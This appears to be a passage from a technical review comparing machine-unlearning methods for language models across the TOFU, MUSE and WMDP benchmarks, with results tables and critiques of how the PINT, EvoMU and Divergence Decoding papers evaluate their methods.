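With ten methods, this gives 2.9 undominated methods on two criteria, 5.1 on three and 8.1 on five.

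*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, comparing ten methods for models that take images as well as text. Its software supports five benchmarks covering privacy, safety and copyright, but the comparison uses only MLLMU-Bench, a privacy benchmark. In the table, robustness means resistance to attempts to recover the forgotten knowledge, and the overall score is an ordinary average. MIP-Editor, MMUnlearner, MANU and SMFA were made for image-and-text models.

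| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 | 0.622 |
| Retrained model | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 | 0.638 |
| GradDiff | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 | 0.647 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 | 0.647 |
| UNDIAL | 0.722 | 0.454 | 0.745 | 0.640 |
| MMUnlearner | 0.739 | 0.411 | 0.745 | 0.632 |
| RMU | 0.707 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.632 |
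| NPO | 0.749 | 0.382 | 0.757 | 0.630 |
| MANU | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.758 | 0.627 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR | 0.694 | 0.391 | 0.767 | 0.617 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.774 | 0.066 | 0.881 | 0.574 |
| SMFA | 0.712 | 0.148 | 0.778 | 0.546 |

Only GradDiff, UNDIAL and MMUnlearner are undominated on forgetting and utility alone. Adding a robustness score raises the number to six. When the paper replaces that score with three, for attacks on the model's weights, inputs and outputs, all ten methods are undominated. Plain gradient ascent is undominated only when robustness is counted, because the model loses most of its utility. It resists attacks well, probably because a model that can hardly answer anything has little to leak.

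GradDiff and MIP-Editor tie for the best average, yet UNDIAL does better than MIP-Editor on both forgetting and utility, though only by 0.005 and 0.003. With a harmonic mean, MIP-Editor would lead with 0.61 and GradDiff would drop to fifth with 0.59. The forgetting score is also doubtful. It separates the original model from the retrained one by only 0.009, and three methods have a better overall score than the retrained model. The study therefore provides little evidence about which method is best even on this benchmark, and none about whether the best method here would also be best on the other four.

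### Seven methods on three tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran the same seven methods on MUSE Books, MUSE News and WMDP's cybersecurity questions, so their results allow a comparison across tasks. Each cell below gives forgetting first and utility second. On Books and News, forgetting is measured by extraction strength (lower is better) and utility by word overlap on retained questions. On cybersecurity, forgetting is measured by accuracy on the hazardous questions and utility by accuracy on MMLU, both in percent. The one new method, CEU, changes the predictions the model trains on, as UNDIAL does.

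| Method | Books | News | Cybersecurity | Tasks where a rival dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.008 / 0.00 | 0.012 / 0.40 | 24.2 / 47.7 | Books, News |
| CEU | 0.008 / 0.00 | 0.008 / 0.00 | 24.6 / 26.9 | Books, cybersecurity |
| NPO | 0.393 / 0.62 | 0.102 / 0.51 | 34.6 / 54.2 | Books |
| SatImp | 0.771 / 0.61 | 0.229 / 0.40 | 41.8 / 56.5 | Books, News |
| SimNPO | 0.141 / 0.51 | 0.178 / 0.41 | 41.9 / 56.6 | Books, News |
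| UNDIAL | 0.023 / 0.63 | 0.011 / 0.19 | 38.3 / 56.0 | News |
| WGA | 0.008 / 0.47 | 0.010 / 0.46 | 24.6 / 25.5 | Cybersecurity |

If we compare the seven methods one task at a time, each is dominated by another method on at least one task. For example, UNDIAL dominates NPO on Books, WGA dominates UNDIAL on News, and GradDiff dominates WGA on cybersecurity. If we instead compare the methods on all six scores together, none is dominated, because no method does at least as well as another on every score.

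Adding a privacy score changes the first of these results. On Books and News, the paper also reports PrivLeak, MUSE's membership inference score, for which the target is zero. If a rival must also be at least as close to zero to dominate a method, UNDIAL and GradDiff become undominated on all three tasks. This is absurd for GradDiff, which has zero utility on Books. UNDIAL is undominated on News only because its PrivLeak of −98.9 is slightly closer to zero than WGA's +101.1, although an attacker could identify the forgotten articles almost perfectly in either case.

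These results come from one setting per method, so a better search over settings could remove some of the reversals. WGA, for example, clearly removes too much on cybersecurity, where MMLU accuracy falls to chance. When WGA is combined with the paper's add-on, which protects the retain set, the model scores 55.0% on MMLU but still answers 38.2% of the hazardous questions correctly.

The results also don't support the idea that the add-on improves every method in every setting. NPO with the add-on is better than plain NPO on all three Books scores but worse on all three News scores. The differences are small enough to be chance, with extraction strength changing by 0.011 on Books and 0.015 on News.

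### PINT in eight settings

Shkabrii and colleagues made the broadest attempt to compare whole frontiers, to avoid judging a method by one badly chosen configuration. They ran PINT, gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU on three TOFU tasks, both MUSE corpora, WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and a test with random noise. The search took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs and covered about 2,400 configurations, an average of 43 for each method on each task.

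The noise test uses a 2.7-billion-parameter model that Martin Pawelczyk, one of PINT's inventors, and Sebastian Bordt had pretrained on 210 billion tokens for an earlier study. In about half of the training batches, they added random noise to one sequence after the model had turned its words into numbers. Training on the noise leaves a faint trace. For a sequence $i$ with noise $\xi_i$ of standard deviation $\varepsilon$, let $\nabla_i$ be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean input. The test computes

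$$I_i=-\frac{\langle \nabla_i,\xi_i\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_i\|_2},\qquad \text{detectability}=\frac{2}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\Phi(I_i)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the model never saw the noise, each $I_i$ follows a standard normal distribution and detectability is about zero. If it did, the values tend to be positive. The task is to remove the traces of 48 noisy sequences from the last tenth of pretraining. Since the noise has nothing to do with the text, the test amounts to membership inference on individual training examples, and it needs no retrained model.

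The paper ranks the methods by the area under their frontiers, which is 1 for a method that reaches the forgetting target without losing utility. On WMDP, only MMLU accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing counts as utility. A model that falls from 58% to 50% on MMLU therefore keeps $25/33=76\%$ of its utility, rather than $50/58=86\%$.

PINT is best on average but not in every setting. The area under its frontier averages 0.95 over six parts, with the three TOFU tasks counted as one, and no baseline averages more than 0.90. In six of the eight individual settings, PINT is either best or within 1% of the best. In the other two, at least one rival has a larger area, so PINT's frontier must fall below that rival's at some point.

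No baseline dominates PINT across all eight settings, because PINT beats them all by a wide margin on the noise test. When it makes the noise undetectable, it keeps 91% of its utility, compared with 63% for the best baseline. But if training time were added as a criterion, PINT would not dominate RMU or gradient ascent either, since they are the fastest methods on every benchmark. On Books, PINT trained for 80 minutes, RMU for 35 and gradient ascent for 31.

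The paper shows the individual areas only in charts, and its text doesn't identify the two settings where PINT falls short or give the order of the six baselines. It does report that UNDIAL and NPO reach unusually high utility on TOFU, and that gradient ascent keeps more utility than RMU on News when the test is for copying.

### Does PINT's lead hold up?

Much of PINT's average lead may come from the noise test. An average lead of 0.05 over six values is 0.30 in total, and the gap in utility on the noise test alone is 0.28 at full forgetting. The gap in area could be smaller, because the area also counts partial forgetting, but it could still account for much of the lead. For someone who only wants to remove author profiles, books or hazardous knowledge, PINT's advantage may be modest.

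The search for settings was also more thorough for some methods than for others. Each method got nine runs on the noise test, but elsewhere Shkabrii and colleagues chose a range of settings for each method and widened it until the results ran from almost no forgetting to the target. They tuned GradDiff's retain weight on TOFU and the noise test but not on MUSE or WMDP, and RMU's on News and WMDP biology but not on Books or cybersecurity. On MUSE, RMU could change only parts of layers 5 to 7, while PINT could change every layer.

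Some of the differences favour the baselines. PINT has only two settings to tune, its learning rate and its forgetting strength, while SimNPO has up to five. A frontier takes the best result at each level of forgetting, so a method with more combinations of settings has more chances of a lucky result. On WMDP, PINT and RMU could change the same layers.

The frontiers come from a single random seed per benchmark, so luck can affect them. The paper repeats some smaller tests with three seeds, including the one on invented people's occupations, but not the main comparison. Without repeats, a method reported as "within 1% of the best" could be slightly ahead or slightly behind.

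Shkabrii and colleagues measure forgetting on TOFU by the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, and on MUSE by questions about the text. Neither score includes membership inference, though removing that privacy test from the TOFU ranking by Dorna and colleagues moved GradDiff from last to first. PINT might do well on such a test, given its result on the noise. But the area treats any forgetting beyond the target as complete success, and this applies to the noise test too. A negative detectability would therefore count as complete forgetting, even though it would also reveal that someone had tampered with the model.

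A cap on utility also affects the result. NPO and UNDIAL train on answers from the TOFU retain set, some of which are also in the utility test, so their utility rises above the original model's. The area counts anything above the original as 100%. Without this cap, NPO and UNDIAL would score better on TOFU. The cap is reasonable if the aim is to preserve a model rather than improve it, and a gain from training on test answers is weak evidence that a method unlearns well. But the cap favors PINT, which mostly lacks this gain because its retain term only keeps representations where they were.

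The utility score also doesn't measure whether answers about forgotten authors make sense. At a moderate forgetting strength, PINT often replaces a forgotten fact with a fluent but made-up answer, as a retrained model would. But in one of three published examples it produces gibberish, and at high strength it gives empty answers to all three questions. Dorna and colleagues include a check for gibberish, and this would lower PINT's score on it.

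Two further tests favour PINT. In the first, every method was set to forget roughly as much of the largest TOFU task as the retrained model. A simple classifier then recovered fewer forgotten tokens from the internal states of the PINT model than from those of any other method's model, which makes it less likely that PINT merely hides the knowledge. PINT also works on a 70-billion-parameter model, where it cuts accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6% and lowers the MMLU score by 0.2 points. No baseline was tested at that size, so the result doesn't show whether PINT would still lead.

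### A new loss for each task

Batorski and Swoboda doubt that a universally best loss function exists, and their system, EvoMU, searches for a new loss on each benchmark. Each search starts from ten losses and revises the best ones twice. It tests 65 losses in all and takes 10 to 20 hours on two GPUs.

EvoMU is a way of finding unlearning losses, and the best ones it finds differ substantially between TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, so its name refers to a different method on each benchmark. Applying the loss from the 10-author TOFU task to every task gives a fairer idea of how one fixed loss performs.

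| Task and measures | Loss found for the task | Loss found for 10 TOFU authors | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 authors: overlap with forgotten answers / utility | 0.04 / 0.58 | 0.23 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.56 |
| News: copying / knowledge / utility | 18.6 / 51.2 / 48.0 | 42.2 / 64.2 / 50.5 | 2.3 / 44.8 / 39.7 |
| Books: copying / knowledge / utility | 0.0 / 7.3 / 53.6 | 40.0 / 28.2 / 46.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 48.3 |
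| WMDP biology: accuracy / MMLU (%) | 25 / 53 | 33 / 62 | 25 / 44 |

The fixed loss works well on the larger TOFU task but leaves much of the copying intact on both Books and News. On WMDP, it keeps nine more points on MMLU than the loss found for that task but removes eight fewer points of hazardous knowledge, so neither is better on both measures.

Baselines beat the specialized losses on several measures. GradDiff has slightly higher utility on the larger TOFU task, 0.59 against 0.58, though it forgets far less. SimNPO removes more copying and knowledge on News, and more knowledge on Books. If a rights holder requires the model to copy and know no more than the retrained model, the specialized loss wins on Books but fails on News, where its knowledge score of 51.2 exceeds the limit of 33.3. GradDiff meets both limits on News, with a utility of 28.2.

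On WMDP biology, the specialized loss dominates all six baselines. Those baselines don't include RMU, which usually leads on this task and is one of the eight baselines on the larger TOFU task. In the 2025 study by Fan and colleagues, which also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU scored 27% on biology and 60% on MMLU. If RMU got the same results in this experiment, the specialized loss would score two points lower on biology, which means more forgetting, but also seven points lower on MMLU.

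The search also rewards over-forgetting. Half of each loss's score is for utility and half is for forgetting, and the forgetting score keeps rising as the model retains less knowledge. On the 10-author TOFU task, the winning loss has the highest utility (0.65, against 0.58 for SimNPO), but it reduces word overlap with the forgotten answers to zero, while the retrained model's overlap is 0.39. Summed over the three forgetting measures, the winning loss's distance from the retrained model is 0.57, compared with 0.26 for SimNPO. RKLD, which trains the model to imitate a teacher that lacks the facts, is closest at 0.20.

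A loss that wins such a search may also do well partly because the system made 65 attempts and judged them by the same kinds of benchmark scores that the paper then reports. Batorski and Swoboda partly address this with an extensive grid search for SimNPO on the larger TOFU task, where SimNPO still trails, but they did not do the same on the other benchmarks.

### Steering with smaller models

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, claim a decisive lead for a method that need not change the original model at all. It trains two small models, one that has learned the forget set and one that has not, and uses the difference between them while the large model is writing. If $\ell_P$ is the large model's scores for the next token, and $\ell_p$ and $\ell_q$ are those of the small models with and without the unwanted knowledge, the adjusted scores are

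$$\hat\ell=\ell_P+\alpha\,(\ell_q-\ell_p).$$

A second version blocks the $k$ tokens that stand out most in the comparison. A third trains the large model to imitate the adjusted scores, so the small models are no longer needed.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, the method beats all twelve baselines overall on the largest TOFU task. The overall scores combine forgetting, privacy and utility in the same way as the ranking by Dorna and colleagues.

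| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, blocking tokens | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Divergence Decoding, adjusting scores | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Divergence Decoding, trained into the model | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| RMU | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
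| UNDIAL | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| SimNPO | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

The token-blocking version dominates ten of the twelve baselines. The exceptions are UNDIAL, which has higher utility, and LUNAR, which barely changes the model. The score-adjusting version comes closest to the retrained model and matches it almost exactly on privacy.

The table also weakens the evidence that SimNPO and RMU change rank between author profiles and hazards. SimNPO led RMU by 0.01 on the 1-billion-parameter model that Dorna and colleagues used. Here RMU leads by 0.08, and the 99% confidence intervals do not overlap. On this model, RMU would rank above SimNPO on both author profiles and hazards. NPO's overall score rises from 0.15 to 0.67, so for the older methods, the choice of model and settings matters at least as much as any difference between tasks.

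Divergence Decoding has a much smaller lead on MUSE News. Merchant and Levy report that it is only marginally better than the strongest baselines on questions about the articles, and less effective at preventing copying, where simple filters can do well. The marginal win is doubtful because they tried many settings for their own method but used the defaults for the others. The best version also depends on the measure, since token blocking is better against copying and score adjustment is slightly better on questions.

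Depending on which small models it uses, the same method can do well on one task and fail on another. Merchant and Levy replaced the small language models with tables of three-word sequences, which need almost no computation. These did surprisingly well in some of the News tests but failed almost entirely on TOFU. Preventing a model from repeating an article takes little more than recognizing its phrases, whereas questions about an author can use quite different words from the text to be forgotten.

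The method also depends on having suitable small models. The best TOFU results use two 1-billion-parameter Llama models, one trained without data on the authors to be forgotten, so the method uses a small version of the retrained model it is meant to match. When the small models came from other families (OLMo, Gemma or Qwen), the overall score fell to between 0.44 and 0.59, no better than SimNPO. Running the small models adds about 25% to the computation needed for each answer from an 8-billion-parameter model.

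Merchant and Levy did not test the method on Books or WMDP, so there is no evidence yet that it leads on novels or hazardous knowledge. Hazardous knowledge would be the harder case for the versions that leave the large model unchanged, because anyone with a copy of its weights could run it without the small models and get the knowledge back.

None of the papers on PINT, EvoMU and Divergence Decoding compares its method with either of the other two. All three report results for forgetting 20 TOFU authors, but they use different measures of forgetting, and Divergence Decoding was tested on a model eight times the size of those used for the other two. It is therefore unclear which of the three would perform best, even on author profiles, the best-studied task.
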